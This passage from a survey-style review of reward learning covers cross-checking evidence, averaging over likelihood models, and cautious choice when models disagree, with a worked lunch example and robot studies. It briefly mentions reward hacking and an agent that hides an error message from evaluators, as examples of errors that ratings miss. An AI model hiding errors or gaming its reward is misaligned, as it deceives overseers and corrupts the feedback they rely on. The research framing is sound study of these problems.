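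In a study with 12 people, both the new starting beliefs and a sentence naming the neglected feature improved the results, and they worked best together. But the researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify the feature itself. In simulation, wrongly flagging a feature made the robot discard good information. When one feature was neglected, telling people to focus on it improved the results at first, but the results then declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant said they would rather do the balancing themselves.

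These questions all concern features the robot already has. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method for teaching it a new feature. To teach "don't move over the laptop", a person guides the arm from above the laptop to somewhere away from it a few times, and a network learns a feature whose value decreases along these paths. The paper itself proposes moving an object while keeping the robot's motion the same. Pushing the arm changes many features at once, but when only an object moves, only that object can explain the correction.

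### Cross-checking kinds of evidence

A developer with several kinds of evidence can infer a reward from each one separately before combining them. If the rewards disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of the likelihood models is probably wrong. Multiplying the probabilities from the start hides the disagreement, because it produces a single compromise. Liang and colleagues found such a disagreement with language models used as shopping chatbots. People rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings much lower once they knew how their purchase had turned out.

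Cross-checking takes more work because the developer has to collect each kind of evidence and build a likelihood model for it, including a separate β, which Ghosal and colleagues fitted using known rewards. It also misses errors that all the evidence shares. An evaluator who can't see that an agent hid an error message will be misled whether they compare two runs, rate one or describe what they liked.

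### Averaging over likelihood models

Instead of choosing one likelihood model, a learner can keep several and weight each by how well it predicts:

P(R | D) = Σ P(R | D, m) × P(m | D)

The sum covers every likelihood model m. In the original lunch example, where cake is worth either 1 more or 1 less than salad, the plain model gave an 88% probability that the person values cake more, and the temptation model gave 2%. With equal starting weights, the average is 39%, which describes much better what ten lunches can show. If the person then orders a week ahead on ten occasions and chooses cake on three of them, the probability falls to about 1%.

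Steinhardt and Evans' second model of Alice, the procrastinator, averaged in this way over noisy optimal planning and different strengths of bias toward the present. They note that its advantage over the first model would grow with a longer deadline.

Averaging over several likelihood models takes more computation than using one, because the learner has to infer rewards under each. It also needs starting weights, which can strongly affect the result when the data don't distinguish between the models. If one model clearly predicts behavior best, it gets nearly all the weight, even though it may lead to the wrong values. Averaging also can't correct for something that every model leaves out.

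A simpler approach is to learn a fixed blend. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) combines two accounts of how people rate behavior, one in which they sort it into classes and one in which they estimate a number. The blend consistently beat earlier methods that learn from ratings, but the ratings in these tests were synthetic.

### Acting cautiously where the models disagree

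An assistant that is 39% sure the person prefers cake still has to order something. Suppose the canteen also sells a sandwich, worth 0.3 less to the person than whichever of the other two they value more. The table shows how much less value each action gives, on average, than the best lunch.

| What the assistant does | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Orders cake, trusting the plain model | 0.61 |
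| Orders salad, trusting the temptation model | 0.39 |
| Orders the sandwich | 0.30 |
| Asks once, then orders | 0.24, plus the cost of asking |

The last row assumes that the person answers with β = 1, so they name the dish they value more 73% of the time. If being asked bothers them as much as losing 0.1, asking isn't worthwhile for a single lunch, but it is if the answer guides two or more. Without asking, the best choice is the sandwich, even though neither model ranks it first. An assistant that never asked would keep ordering it and lose 0.3 every day.

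Caution works only if the measured uncertainty reflects the errors that matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) adjusts an action's score for uncertainty, measured by how much several networks disagree about the action's value and how much people disagree when rating it. The paper explicitly assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a function of this uncertainty. That is reasonable when the error comes from having too little data. But if none of the raters can see the hidden error message, they will agree with one another, and networks trained on their ratings will probably agree too.

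*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the rater's reliability vary with the context and calculates a confidence interval for each answer's reward. The system then generates several answers and returns the one with the highest lower bound, so it may choose an answer with a slightly lower estimated reward if that estimate is more certain. The method did well in simulations and on language-model data. The intervals account for limited data and differences in reliability, but they assume that one likelihood model has the right form.

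For language models, the main gap is the lack of tests between rival likelihood models. No published study seems to have applied the whole procedure to raters of chat answers, from simulated recovery to new comparisons chosen because the rival models predict different choices. Nor does any study seem to have tested whether a falling β would reveal that a chat assistant's reward model lacks something people value, or whether an assistant does better by acting cautiously when rival likelihood models disagree. The robot experiments suggest that such tests are worth trying, but those experiments involved only a handful of features, and the researchers knew the right answer.
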